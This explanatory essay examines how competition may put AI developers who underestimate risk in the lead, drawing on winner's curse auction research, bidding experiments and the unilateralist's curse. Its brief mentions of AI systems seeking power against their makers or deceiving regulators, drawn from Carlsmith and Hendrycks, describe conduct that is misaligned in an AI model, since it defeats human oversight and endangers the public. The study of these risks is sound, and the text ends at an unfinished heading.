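# How competition can select AI developers who underweight risk

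## What it means for competition to select developers who underweight risk

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. These companies compete for customers, money and staff, and people in the field disagree, sometimes widely, about how dangerous the technology is. Several writers on AI risk have argued that when developers disagree in this way, competition tends to put the less worried ones in the lead. This claim is about which developers end up leading, whereas the more familiar complaint about AI races is that rivalry pushes all of them to cut corners. The claim could hold even if no company ever cut a corner that it believed mattered.

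Suppose five developers have each built much the same system. Releasing it today would carry a 10% chance of a serious accident, and safety work lowers that chance by one percentage point a month. The developers care equally about the public, and each will release its system once it believes the chance has fallen to 5%. None of them can observe the true figure, so each relies on its own tests. The tests are all equally good, but today's five estimates are 6%, 8%, 10%, 12% and 14%, which average to the true 10%.

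If those errors persist, the developer at 6% releases after one month. It believes that the chance of an accident is 5%, and in fact the chance is 9%. The developer with the accurate estimate would have waited five months, and the gloomiest one nine. Nobody here was reckless, or greedy, or worse at testing than the others. But the first release comes from the company whose error ran furthest in the dangerous direction. (Auction theorists know a relative of this problem as the winner's curse, since the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize. Where a single actor's mistake is enough to cause the harm, the name is the unilateralist's curse.)

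### Selection, incentive and motivated reasoning

A selection effect changes which actors lead or survive without changing any actor's beliefs or conduct. Each of the five developers above acts as it would have alone, and competition only determines whose decision takes effect.

An incentive effect is a pressure that makes the same actor behave differently than it would without rivals. Suppose all five developers have the correct estimate of 10%, and the first release will capture most of the market. Each now fears losing everything if it waits, so each raises the risk it will accept from 5% to 9%. The release again comes after one month, at a true risk of 9%, but this time all the developers know the risk. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, describe a similar race in which both teams may understand how hard it is to make the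 system safe and still feel tempted to move resources from safety to capability.

Motivated reasoning is a third route, in which a developer comes to believe what suits it. Suppose a company's tests put the risk at 10%, but its investors are impatient. The company reviews the results, decides that the worst ones were flukes, and lowers its estimate to 6%. It then sincerely applies its 5% rule and releases after one month, when the true risk is 9%.

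An outsider who sees only the release can't tell these cases apart, because the date and the danger are the same in each. To distinguish them, the outsider would need to observe the same developer under different conditions, or observe the developers who did not release.

If a developer slows down when its rivals drop out, or when it is convinced that they have, an incentive was at work. The optimist with the 6% estimate would still release after one month if it had no rivals. To identify motivated reasoning, it helps to know when the estimate moved, which requires the company's figure from before it had money riding on the answer. Its verdict on a rival's nearly identical system would also help, because a company that keeps finding its own systems safe and nearly identical ones dangerous is not making random errors. Selection can't be detected in any single company's history. It appears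 only across the whole field, as a gap between the estimates of developers who lead and the estimates of those who trailed, gave up or never entered, so a study of only the leaders will miss it.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants competed in a repeated race in which unsafe choices brought faster progress and a growing risk to the person who made them. Their unsafe choices depended on the state of the race, but not on the level of risk or their own attitudes to risk. We would expect this pattern from an incentive effect, in which the same person chooses safely or unsafely depending on who is ahead. It is evidence against the idea that bolder people simply end up in front, at least in that setting. The result applies less directly to the five developers, who share one attitude to risk but differ in their estimates of it. Participants'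 unsafe choices also endangered only themselves, whereas most of the harms people fear from AI would affect others.

### What counts as underweighting risk

A developer underweights risk if it judges a harm less likely than it is, overrates its own safeguards, or gives too little weight to harm that falls on others. Random error alone can cause the first, as in the example, and the second. A developer that tests a filter against a thousand attacks that happen to be easy, for instance, will overrate the filter. Giving too little weight to harm that falls on others must come from the developer's values, or from its knowing that somebody else will bear the loss, rather than from random error.

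*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) analyzes how AI systems that seek power against their makers' wishes might come into use. It lists reasons why some developers will be less careful than others, including overconfidence in the system they have built, dismissiveness about the harm it could do, more concern for profit or power than for social costs, a greater tolerance for risk, and a belief that they have more to gain. The last two are not always cases of underweighting risk. A developer that sees a danger accurately and accepts it for a large benefit has not underweighted it, unless the danger falls mostly on other people.

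Shared harm is damage that falls on rivals and outsiders as well as on the developer that caused it. Carlsmith compares it to carbon emissions, where the emitter suffers only a small fraction of the harm. He notes that the comparison is imperfect, because an AI accident on the scale of an engineered virus could also quickly harm the people who caused it.

The risk of a disaster that would ruin every developer may not be enough to make them wait. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theoretic model of the race to artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks), gives a reason why. To simplify its reasoning, let *W* be the value of going first, *L* the value of coming second, *p* the chance of catastrophe and *D* the damage a catastrophe does to each player. Deploying now is worth *W − pD*. If a rival will deploy the same system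 anyway, waiting is worth *L − pD*. The difference is *W − L*, so the size of *D* does not affect the choice.

The size of the disaster drops out of the developer's decision only if the rival is certain to go ahead anyway. If the rival goes ahead only with probability *q*, waiting spares the developer an expected loss of *(1 − q)pD*, so the size matters again. Still, the same cancellation applies to selection. Harm that hits all competitors equally doesn't change their ranking, so the company that caused it doesn't fall behind the others.

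The safety-performance trade-off is the speed or capability that a developer gives up for each gain in safety. In the example, it was one month per percentage point. If it were zero, the optimist would have no head start and the selection effect would vanish. For some kinds of safety it is plausibly near zero, or even negative, because customers will not pay for a system that ignores instructions or visibly misbehaves. Carlsmith expects even very incautious developers to do a good deal of testing for that reason. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also lists the benefits of reliable systems among the things that can keep competition from eroding safety. The trade-off matters for the remaining kinds of safety, which protect against failures that are rare, are delayed, or would appear only after release.

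### The argument in four steps

Put together, the claim is this:

1. Developers differ in how they judge the risk of the systems they build.
2. Those with lower estimates act faster. They release earlier, test for less time and scale up sooner.
3. Customers, investors and recruits reward faster action before any harm shows.
4. So the developers in the lead are disproportionately those with low estimates.

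"Disproportionately" means only that low estimates of risk will be more common among leading developers than in the field at large. A company can also lead because it has better engineers or more chips.

Step 4 shows only that the leaders' risk estimates are low *compared with other developers'*. Concluding that they underweight risk also requires assuming that the field as a whole estimates risk about right or too low. The example meets this condition because its five estimates average out to the true risk. If developers in general exaggerated the danger, the same process would favor those who exaggerated least, and some of their estimates might be correct.

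### Who has made the claim about AI companies

AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* makes an older, similar argument about forecasts. It proposes that people who are optimistic about AI progress are more likely to enter the field, so experts in the field will tend to expect human-level AI too early, by an estimated margin of decades. Optimism about progress is a different trait from underweighting risk, since someone who expects powerful AI soon may well be more frightened of it than average.

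Carlsmith makes the clearest statement about risk itself. He reasons that once several actors can build a dangerous system, they will vary in their beliefs, values and incentives, and some will not be careful even if most are. Those who invest less in safety might then scale up faster. If the others cut back on safety to keep pace, the result is the ordinary race, but if they hold to their standards, the selection effect is at its purest, and the most powerful systems may end up with "the least cautious and socially responsible actors".

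Carlsmith hedges this claim more than people who repeat it usually do. He points out that responsibility also correlates with talent and access to resources, which would favor responsible developers. Drug companies also have first-mover advantages, but there is no obvious race to the bottom on drug safety, possibly because regulation and liability prevent it. He treats the matter as an empirical question and mentions the winner's curse in one line of a footnote.

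In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) puts the idea in evolutionary terms. He writes that a business that can steal trade secrets or deceive regulators without getting caught has an edge over one that refuses on principle to commit fraud. His main subject is which AI systems will spread, and he uses companies largely as an illustration. He also attributes the edge to a lack of scruple, and doesn't discuss honest companies that happen to underestimate risk.

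Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) describe something close to that company in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They argue that even developers who try to act responsibly are likely to disagree about what is safe, and that the least cautious may then determine the outcome. They add that actors who disregard safety entirely may reach superintelligence first, citing work as early as a 2016 essay by Lukas Gloor. As evidence that attitudes vary, they cite a 2020 survey that counted 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. The survey supports step 1, but it doesn't show that the dismissive programmes got ahead.

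*Making Sense of the Death Race* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025), an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that people who really understood the threat from superintelligence "simply didn't start AI companies", while those who did had found some way to convince themselves that things would be fine. On this account, selection happens when companies are founded, before any product exists, and it selects for motivated reasoning. The supplement also gives a simpler explanation, that people who overrate a start-up's chances tend to be the ones who found start-ups. Yudkowsky and Soares see some truth in the pure incentive explanation ("someone else will build it anyway") but think it explains less than cynics suppose.

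One difficulty is that some of these founders don't sound optimistic. Yudkowsky and Soares quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at between 10 and 25 percent. They reply that such figures are probably still too low, and that people who state them so calmly may not believe them in any deep way. They may be right, but they label much of the psychology as guesswork, and calling a stated risk of 25 percent underweighting requires a separate estimate of the true risk. They argue in the book that the true risk is much higher, and a reader who doesn't accept that argument has less reason to accept their diagnosis of the founders.

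The LessWrong forum post *irresponsible companies can be made of responsible employees* applies the claim to how companies work internally. It argues that because companies compete and evolve, the most successful should have "adaptations" that serve the bottom line, such as hiring people who won't object, even if nobody planned them. In the comments, an OpenAI employee said that selective hiring was very real, that many people who worry about extinction refuse to join, and that those who care a lot often leave, in large part because of the stress. The employee knew of only one dismissal that anyone could attribute to acting on such worries, and thought that most of the worried people who left had felt sidelined or unhappy and had chosen to go.

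## The winner's curse in auctions

The five developers' errors in the example above were invented and spread evenly around the truth. Auction theorists have worked out how far the most optimistic of several estimates usually is from the truth, and how a bidder who understands this can respond. They also have decades of experiments and drilling records to draw on, while nobody has comparable evidence for AI.

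In a common-value auction, the item is worth the same to every bidder, but each bidder can only estimate that worth. The standard example is the right to drill for oil under a patch of seabed. The oil will sell for the same price whoever pumps it, but nobody knows how much is there until somebody drills. In a private-value auction, each bidder knows what the item is worth to them, and these values differ because bidders want it for different reasons. Most real auctions have some of both, as Kagel and Levin (2001) point out in *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse*. For example, the buyer of a painting may want both to enjoy it and to resell it.

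### Why the highest of several fair estimates is too high

Suppose a lease is worth $100 million, and each company's geologists produce an estimate equal to that value plus a random error. The errors follow a normal distribution with an average of zero and a standard deviation of $20 million, so about two-thirds of the estimates fall between $80 million and $120 million. Each estimate is unbiased, so a company estimating many such leases would be right on average.

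When two companies estimate the same lease, the midpoint of their estimates is right on average. The two estimates differ by about 22.6 on average, and the higher one is above the midpoint by half that difference. So the higher estimate averages about 111, even though each company's own estimates average 100.

With more companies, the highest estimate tends to be higher. It falls below 100 only if every estimate does, which happens one time in 4 with two companies, one time in 32 with five, and one time in 1,024 with ten. (In general, the chance that the highest of *n* independent estimates falls below *x* is *F(x)ⁿ*, where *F(x)* is the chance that a single estimate does.) For these errors, the highest estimate averages about 123 with five companies and 131 with ten. The excess over 100 also grows in proportion to the standard deviation of the errors, so if that were 40, the highest of five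 estimates would average about 147.

A company that bids its estimate will therefore tend to win the leases it overrated, even if its errors cancel out over all the leases it evaluated. *On Competitive Bidding* (Oren and Williams, 1975) checks this reasoning with a formal model and finds that it holds much more generally than in the oil industry.

### Bid shading

The remedy is bid shading, which means bidding below one's estimate because a winning estimate is probably too high. Suppose each of five companies subtracts 23 from its estimate and bids the result. The company with the highest estimate still wins, but its bid now averages 100, so it breaks even over many leases. With two companies the necessary cut is 11, and with ten it is 31. The cut grows because having the highest of ten estimates is stronger evidence of an overestimate than having the higher of two.

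A company can do this without seeing its rivals' estimates. It has to ask what the lease would be worth if its own estimate turned out to be the highest, and bid on that basis. A rational bidder will then bid a little lower still, since it wants to do better than break even, and will make a profit on average. *The Winner's Curse* (Thaler, 1988) notes that the curse can't occur if all the bidders are rational. It also explains that the right bid is hard to find because, with more rivals, a company must bid higher to win but should also more strongly suspect that its estimate was too high if it does.

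Kagel and Levin's experiments use a simpler distribution, in which the errors are spread evenly between −*ε* and +*ε*. The highest of *n* estimates then exceeds the true value by *ε(n − 1)/(n + 1)* on average. If *ε* is $12, a bidder must subtract $7.20 against three rivals and $9 against six to break even. To make a profit, the bidder subtracts about *2ε/(n + 1)* more, which is $4.80 against three rivals and $3 against six. The total is $12 in both cases, but with more rivals, more of it corrects for the overestimate and less is profit.

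If all the companies shade their bids alike, the most optimistic one still wins the lease, but at a lower price. This selection is a statistical effect that occurs even when every company bids rationally, whereas the loss comes from failing to allow for it. Economists have used "winner's curse" for both the selection and the loss, which is one reason they have argued so much about whether it exists.

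### Where the idea came from

In the early 1960s the American oil company Atlantic Refining won almost everything it bid on at a sale of leases in the Gulf of Mexico, and was then short of money for a couple of years. Ed Capen, of its research department, described what followed in AAPG Explorer, a magazine for petroleum geologists. Before the next sale, several departments corrected for the overbidding without telling one another. The geologists lowered their odds of finding oil, the geophysicists shrank their targets, and a researcher named Bill Campbell took off about another 30%, which left the company's bids so low that it bought nothing.

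Campbell and Bob Clapp then built a simulation that ran the bidding 20,000 times. Capen took over Campbell's part of the work, and in 1971 the three published the article that introduced the term "winner's curse". Thaler reports some of their data. The highest serious bid for a tract was commonly 5 to 10 times the lowest, and sometimes 100 times. At a 1969 sale on Alaska's North Slope, the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids $370 million. On 77% of the tracts, the winner bid at least twice as much as the runner-up. Capen, Clapp and Campbell also claimed that since 1950 the industry had earned less in the Gulf than it would have at "the local credit union".

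These figures show that companies disagreed greatly, and that the winner usually bid far more than anyone else. Thaler concedes that they don't show that anyone bid irrationally. Some of the low bids may have come from companies hoping that nobody else would bid.

The resulting advice was to bid around 30% of one's own estimate, adjusted for the competition and the uncertainty. Capen recalled that many managers disliked this advice because lower bids win fewer leases, and they would rather buy leases than maximize profit. The results of a sale often took five to ten years to appear, and by then the people responsible had moved on.

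Atlantic had a reason to publish its method, which one of its vice presidents called "legalized collusion". If every company lowered its bids, the industry would pay the government less. Kagel and Levin mention that economists also suspected this motive, since complaining of a winner's curse can get rivals to bid less. This made the companies' claims of losses harder to trust.

### What bidders do in the laboratory

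Experimenters can avoid this difficulty because they know what the item is worth. Bazerman and Samuelson (1983), in *I Won the Auction but Don't Want the Prize*, had 419 business students in 12 classes bid on jars of coins and on paper clips with an assigned cash value. Each lot was worth $8, but the students didn't know that. The 48 auctions had 4 to 26 bidders each, and the students didn't learn any results until the end.

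The students' estimates averaged $5.13, which was much too low, but the average winning bid was $10.01, so winners lost about $2 on average. A cautious average therefore does not guarantee a cautious winner, which matters for the argument about AI developers. However, the students' bids also varied for reasons other than their estimates, and the authors note that a handful of grossly inflated bids had a large effect on the average winning bid.

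Students hardly lowered their bids to account for more rivals or greater uncertainty, both of which make the curse worse. The number of rivals had no measurable effect on their bids, and when a student's own range of uncertainty widened by a dollar, the bid fell by three cents.

Beginners also did badly in an experiment that showed them the results of each auction. Kagel and Levin gave their bidders money to start with, ran a series of auctions, and after each one showed everybody all the bids, all the estimates and the true value. Anyone who ran out of money had to stop. In the beginners' first nine auctions, the winners lost $2.57 on average, where rational bidders would have made $1.90, and 40% of the beginners went bankrupt. 82% of the winning bids were above the break-even level, so a few wild bids can't explain the losses.

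Experienced bidders made money in small groups but lost it in larger ones. Kagel and Levin (1986), in *The Winner's Curse and Public Information in Common Value Auctions*, tested people who had already taken part in at least one such experiment. In groups of three or four, they made $4.32 per auction, while rational bidders would have made $7.48. In groups of six or seven, the same people lost $0.54 per auction, when they could have made $4.82. They bid more aggressively when they had more rivals, which suggests that they had learned what worked in a small group without learning why.

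Bidders with still more experience largely stopped losing money, though they earned much less than they could have. Some of the improvement may have come from a second selection effect, the bankruptcy of the worst overbidders. In *First-Price Common Value Auctions*, Kagel, Levin and colleagues (1989) attribute the return to profit to both experience and these bankruptcies.

In 1991 the economists Hansen and Lott argued that overbidding might have been a sensible gamble, because a bidder who can't lose more than the starting money has less reason to be careful. Overbidding would then be a response to incentives rather than a mistake about the value. Kagel and Levin replied with simulations in which a bidder holding as little as $4.50 gained nothing by overbidding, and 48 of their 50 bidders had always held at least that much. In *The Winner's Curse: Experiments with Buyers and with Sellers*,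 Lind and Plott repeated the experiments with bidders who had other sources of income and had agreed to work off any debts, and largely confirmed the original results. So limited losses probably don't explain the overbidding in the laboratory, although they could still matter a great deal elsewhere.

Kagel and Levin, with Douglas Dyer, also tested managers from construction firms, who bid for contracts as part of their work, and found that they did no better than students. The researchers suspected that the managers had learned rules of thumb that protected them in their own trade but were useless in an unfamiliar setting.

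Another experiment Thaler describes shows how slow learning can be. A buyer makes an offer for a company whose value to its owner is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100 a share. The owner knows the value and accepts any offer that covers it, and the company is worth 50% more to the buyer. If the buyer offers $60, the owner accepts only if the company is worth $60 or less to the owner. Its average value in those cases is $30 to the owner and $45 to the buyer, so the buyer loses $15 on average. Any offer above zero loses money on average for the same reason. Of 69 students who played 20 rounds for money and saw the result each time, five learned to offer a dollar or less.

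### Did the oil companies really lose money?

The first detailed accounting seemed to support Capen and his colleagues. In 1983 results reported by Thaler, Walter Mead and two co-authors examined 1,223 Gulf leases sold between 1954 and 1969 and found an average loss of $192,128 per lease. Of these leases, 62% produced no oil or gas, and only 22% made a profit. However, the calculation discounted future income at 12.5% a year, which greatly reduces the value of income from wells that take years to pay.

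Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau (1987), in *Information, Returns, and Bidding Behavior in OCS Auctions*, used a discount rate of 5% after inflation and concluded that the companies had made money overall. They also calculated what each company would have earned if it had multiplied all its bids by a constant while its rivals' bids stayed the same. According to Thaler's summary, 12 of the 18 main bidders would have earned more by bidding less, and Texaco would have earned the most by bidding 15% of what it did. Still, the economists judged that most companies seemed to know they had overestimated the value of the tracts they won, even if some underestimated by how much.

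Profits in their data were negative on tracts with seven or more bidders, which is where the curse should be worst. But they had another explanation that fitted equally well, which was that the companies may not have known how many rivals they faced. A company that lowers its bid by the right amount for three rivals will overpay when six turn up, even if its reasoning is sound.

Hendricks, Pinkse and Porter (2003), in *Empirical Implications of Equilibrium Bidding in First-Price, Symmetric, Common Value Auctions*, returned to the question with a better measure of competition, the number of companies that had shown interest in the surrounding area. They rejected a model in which companies ignore the bad news in winning. On tracts with more than six potential bidders, the companies' behavior was consistent with rational bidding. They found overbidding on the less competitive tracts and attributed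 it to companies overestimating the tracts' value. This is the opposite of the laboratory pattern, in which people did well against a few rivals and badly against many.

The leases in that study date from 1954 to 1970, so most of the industry seems to have been correcting for the curse before anyone published a name for it. The oil companies had large sums of their own at stake, many sales to learn from, and staff who estimated value full-time. These auctions did select for optimists, consistent with the theory. How often the winners overpaid as a result is still disputed, but the better evidence suggests that it was less often than Capen and his colleagues believed.

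### The optimizer's curse

A similar error can arise without rivals. Someone who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate will tend to pick an option they have overrated. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006, though others had noticed it earlier. Thaler cites work from 1974 on companies that choose among many investment projects. Even if the forecasts are unbiased across all the projects considered, the chosen projects will tend to earn less than forecast.

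The same arithmetic applies to a developer with no competitor. Suppose it builds ten versions of a safeguard, all of which would score 100 on a perfect test, and its real test is unbiased with a standard deviation of 20. It uses the version with the best score, which will average 131, so it will overrate its safeguard by 31 points on average.

The highest-scoring option is often the best one available, so the developer may choose well and still be wrong to believe the score. It can correct this error alone by testing the chosen version again or by moving its estimate toward what similar safeguards usually achieve. In an auction, the selection happens between companies, and each company sees only its own estimate. An AI developer could have both problems if it chooses the safeguard it overrates most, then releases first because it overrates that safeguard more than its rivals overrate theirs.

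### Comparing an auction with the release of an AI system

| | Oil-lease auction | AI release |
|---|---|---|
| What the winner gets | The right to drill | The advantage of going first |
| What each competitor estimates | The value of the oil | The chance and size of the harm |
| What counts as a high bid | A large sum of money | An early release, with less safety work |
| What the winner pays | Its bid, known in advance | The harm that follows, unknown in advance |
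| Who else is affected | The seller, who gains from an overbid | Rivals and the public, who may share the harm |
| When the error appears | After drilling, often within ten years | After an accident, or never |

An oil company knows what it will pay and has to guess what it will get. An AI developer may have a fair idea of what going first is worth but has to guess how much harm it could cause, so its position is closer to that of a firm bidding for a building contract. In that kind of auction, firms estimate the cost of the same job and the lowest bid wins, so the winner tends to be a firm that underestimated the cost rather than one that overestimated the value. If the true cost is 100 and the errors have a standard deviation of 20, the lowest of five estimates averages 77.

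The value in this case is only partly common. If several developers have built similar systems, and the feared harm would fall on the whole world, then the risk is much the same whoever releases first. But one developer may have a lower estimate because its safeguards really are better, and then it should go first. If real differences in safety and errors of measurement are independent, normally distributed and equally spread, then on average half of the leader's apparent advantage in safety is real and half is error. So the winner's curse applies to AI developers to the extent that they disagree about the same danger, and it weakens as the actual dangers of their systems diverge. Developers also differ in what they stand to gain from a release, and that part of the value is private.

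In an auction, the winner pays for its own error. If a company overpays for a lease by $10 million, the government is $10 million richer, and the company has a strong reason to do better next time. An AI accident enriches nobody, and much of the damage may fall on people who had no part in the decision. (Insurers and lenders that underprice risk are an intermediate case, since they collect money first and suffer much of the loss later.) This makes the AI case worse, because the developer has less reason to correct its estimate and may never bear the kind of losses that overbidders in the laboratory learned from or were bankrupted by. Hansen and Lott's objection also has more force here than it had in the experiments, because a company facing a harm larger than its total assets can't lose more than it has.

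Developers also get poorer feedback than bidders. Kagel and Levin's bidders saw every estimate and the true value within minutes, yet many still took several sessions to stop losing money. If a developer releases a system after estimating a 5% chance of a serious accident, and the true chance is 9%, it will usually see no accident and may reasonably take this as a sign that its estimate was right.

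A developer can shade its own estimate without knowing its rivals' estimates, as bidders in a sealed auction do, but it needs to know roughly how many rivals could release a similar system and how widely their estimates tend to differ from the truth. Both are harder to judge in AI than in oil. The oil companies in the Gulf had scouts who watched for rival survey ships, and even they may have misjudged how many competitors they had on a given tract. Shading also can't correct an error that everyone shares. If all the developers rely on the same flawed test, their estimates will lie close together, and a developer that looks at the spread will conclude that it needs only a small correction.

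A developer can learn only a little from the fact that nobody has released a system yet. In an open auction with rising prices, bidders can see the price at which each rival drops out, and Kagel and Levin found that beginners suffered less from the winner's curse in these auctions. A developer thinking of going first sees only that its rivals have not released. They may think the system is dangerous, or they may not have finished building it.

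Published test results would give a developer more information about risk. In one experiment, Kagel and Levin announced the lowest estimate of the item's value to all bidders before the bidding. With six or seven rational bidders, this should have raised the seller's income by $1.78 per auction. Income fell by $1.79 instead, which Kagel and Levin attribute to the most optimistic bidders revising their estimates downward. Results from the most worried developer might similarly make an overconfident rival more cautious, if the rival believes they apply to its own system.

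Bid shading can also fail inside a company. A geologist at a major oil company told Kagel and Levin that when the bidding department cut its bids so far that it won very few leases, the geologists raised their estimates. They loved to drill and could drill only on leases the company won. If an AI developer added a fixed margin to every risk estimate, its staff might likewise submit lower estimates.

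But suppose the five developers from the first section all correct for the winner's curse. Each knows that the lowest of five estimates is likely to be about four percentage points too low, so each adds four points to its own. The optimist then works with 10% instead of 6% and waits five months instead of one. It still releases first, but no longer too early, because the true risk is 5% by then.

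If only the optimist shades, the developer at 8% releases first, after three months, at a true risk of 7%. Thaler describes the same predicament for an oil company that discovers the curse before its rivals do, bids correctly, and wins very few leases. That company keeps its money, but a developer that waits can still suffer from an accident caused by a rival's release.

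## The unilateralist's curse, where one actor is enough

A careful developer can still be harmed by its rivals' mistakes, which is one case of a wider problem. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) argue that when any one of several well-meaning actors can act alone, harmful acts will happen too often.

Many people in nineteenth-century Australia could have introduced wild rabbits. In 1859 one of them, a rich landowner named Thomas Austin, had a dozen or two shipped from England. He thought they could do little harm and would give him something to hunt, but their descendants ruined large areas of farmland. In 1979 the *Progressive*, an American magazine, published the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb, with results that are harder to judge. Until then, as far as anyone knew, only four governments had the secret, and all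 four had kept it. The magazine's staff pieced it together and decided that nuclear secrecy was doing more harm than publication would.

### The model

The model has *n* agents, and any of them can carry out the act. The act contributes the same amount, *V*, to the common good whichever agent does it, but nobody knows *V*. Each agent's estimate equals *V* plus a random error, which averages zero and is independent of the other agents' errors. All the agents want what is best for everyone, and each goes ahead if its own estimate is above zero.

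Let *F(x)* be the chance that an agent's error is smaller than *x*. An agent leaves a harmful act alone if its error is smaller than *−V*, and the act is avoided only if all *n* agents leave it alone. So the chance that at least one agent goes ahead is *1 − F(−V)ⁿ*.

Suppose an act has a true value of −1, and each agent's estimate of that value has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. An agent goes ahead only if it overestimates the value by more than 1, which has about a 16% chance of happening. The chance that at least one agent goes ahead is 58% with five agents and 82% with ten. Bostrom and colleagues also imagine that any of the world's twenty most technologically advanced nations could cool the planet by releasing sulfate particles. If those nations fitted this example, the chance that at least one would go ahead would be 97%.

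Nobody in the model is selfish, and nobody is optimistic by temperament. The harmful act happens because the highest estimate decides.

Good acts also need only one supporter. If an act's true value is +1, a lone agent will wrongly pass it up 16% of the time, but five agents will all pass it up only about one time in 10,000. A larger group therefore misses fewer good acts but carries out more harmful ones, and its overall record depends on how many of the acts open to it are good.

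Very harmful acts are less likely to go ahead. At a true value of −2, at least one of five agents goes ahead 11% of the time, and at −3 less than 1% of the time. But this depends on how large the harm is compared with the errors in the agents' estimates. If those errors have a standard deviation of 3, an act worth −3 is as likely to go ahead as the act worth −1 was before, so a disaster's size does little to prevent it if nobody can estimate that size well.

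*The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, also considers agents who tend to be too pessimistic. If the estimates in the original example are too low by 1 on average, at least one of five agents goes ahead only 11% of the time. With fifty agents, the figure rises to 68%. So a field that overestimates a danger on the whole can still include someone who goes ahead when they shouldn't.

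### How it differs from the winner's curse

In the unilateralist's curse, as in an auction, the highest estimate decides the outcome, but the agents have no prize to win and needn't be rivals. An altruist who thinks the act worthwhile is just as happy for somebody else to do it. Adding bidders to an auction affects who gets the lease and at what price, whereas adding agents affects whether the act happens at all. If the act is harmful, everybody bears the loss, including those who judged it correctly.

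*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* uses the term "unilateralist's curse" for a different problem. In its model, a developer that thinks it is safer than its rival becomes more willing to race as the feared disaster gets worse, because it wants to keep the rival from winning. This is an incentive effect, since it would disappear without the rival. It also speeds up the most worried developers, whereas in the original unilateralist's curse the least worried developer makes the decision.

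### When the agents read the same evidence

AI developers read much of the same research and run some of the same tests, so their errors are probably correlated. The table shows how often an act worth −1 goes ahead at different levels of correlation. In the last row, five agents take a majority vote instead of acting alone.

| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 | Correlation of 0.9 | Identical errors |
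|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 16% | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| Five agents | 58% | 41% | 26% | 16% |
| Ten agents | 82% | 54% | 30% | 16% |
| Five agents, majority vote | 3% | 11% | 15% | 16% |

Correlation weakens the curse because the group has fewer separate chances to be wrong. Ten agents whose errors have a correlation of 0.9 are about as likely to do the harmful thing as two agents with independent errors. But correlation also makes the vote less effective, because agents who share an error can't outvote it. If the errors are identical, the five agents act as one and the selection effect disappears, but about one time in six they will all go ahead with something harmful.

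This means that independent tests are more useful than a shared one if AI developers combine the results, but more dangerous if each developer acts alone.

### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues propose a *principle of conformity*, under which an agent acting for the common good should become less willing to act alone, to the point where the group no longer acts too often. They describe three ways to follow it.

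The first is to share evidence and reasoning before anybody acts. If the five agents with independent errors averaged their estimates, the harmful act would go ahead only about 1% of the time. But the agents may not know who the others are, and people who have seen the same evidence can still disagree. Sometimes sharing the evidence is itself the dangerous act. In one of the paper's examples, scientists accidentally create an airborne strain of HIV and must decide whether to tell anyone.

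The second is for each agent to correct its own estimate, as a bidder does when shading a bid. An agent's choice matters only if all the others have decided against the act, so the agent should estimate what the act would be worth in that case. Suppose the agents know that acts of this kind have true values that average zero, with a standard deviation of 1. With two agents, each should then go ahead only if its estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1. At the four-agent threshold, at least one agent carries out an act worth −1 about 9% of the time, instead of 50%. But all four now pass up an act worth +1 about 6% of the time, which almost never happens without the correction.

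Armstrong (2012), in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*, shows that when identical altruists can't communicate, the best rule for them all to follow is also stable, because none of them could improve the outcome by departing from it alone.

The forum post *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that people often forget that the curse applies only to agents who naively follow their own estimates. For example, five scientists might each get a private hint, right 75% of the time, about whether publishing a paper would do good. If they all follow their hints, a scientist with a favorable one affects the outcome only when the other four hints were unfavorable. In that case the chance that publication would do good is less than 4%, so she should not publish. But if they all reason this way, she can learn nothing about the others' hints from the fact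 that they didn't publish, and she should go back to trusting her own.

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* works out a solution in which each agent acts on a favorable hint only some of the time, about 15% when there are 15 agents. A harmful paper is then published 43% of the time, compared with 99% if everyone always followed their hints. A beneficial paper goes unpublished 18% of the time. A majority vote would be wrong less than 2% of the time, so being rational helps these agents much less than talking to one another would.

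People may not manage even this correction. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) compares several theories of bidding with the results of an experiment that Holt and Sherman published in 1994. In one version of the experiment, people bid 3.78 on average, while a fully rational bidder would have bid about 3. In another, where ignoring what winning reveals should make people bid too low, they bid 0.74 instead of about 1. In a third, where what winning revealed made no difference, they bid 2.03, and the right bid was about 2. So the bidders seem to have erred by ignoring what winning would reveal, rather than by being too eager to win. Bostrom and colleagues themselves think this kind of self-correction will usually be too hard for real people.

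The third way of following the principle changes who decides without changing anyone's beliefs. Even letting the tallest agent decide would remove the curse, because the decision would no longer go to whoever was most optimistic. More practically, the agents can defer to existing laws and customs, or hold a majority vote and obey it. If they can't communicate, each can go ahead only if it expects most of the others would approve. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA (DNA combined from different sources) until they could discuss its safety together. They kept to this until a conference at Asilomar produced guidelines the next year.

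Holding a vote requires deciding who takes part. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some people are unable to carry out an act only because they thought it was a bad idea and never developed the means. A vote among those who are able would exclude these people. In AI, a vote among frontier developers would exclude everyone who had declined to build frontier systems because they seemed too dangerous. Even the median voter could then be too optimistic, so the vote can't undo the selection that happened when people decided whether to enter the field.

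### Is the curse a problem in practice?

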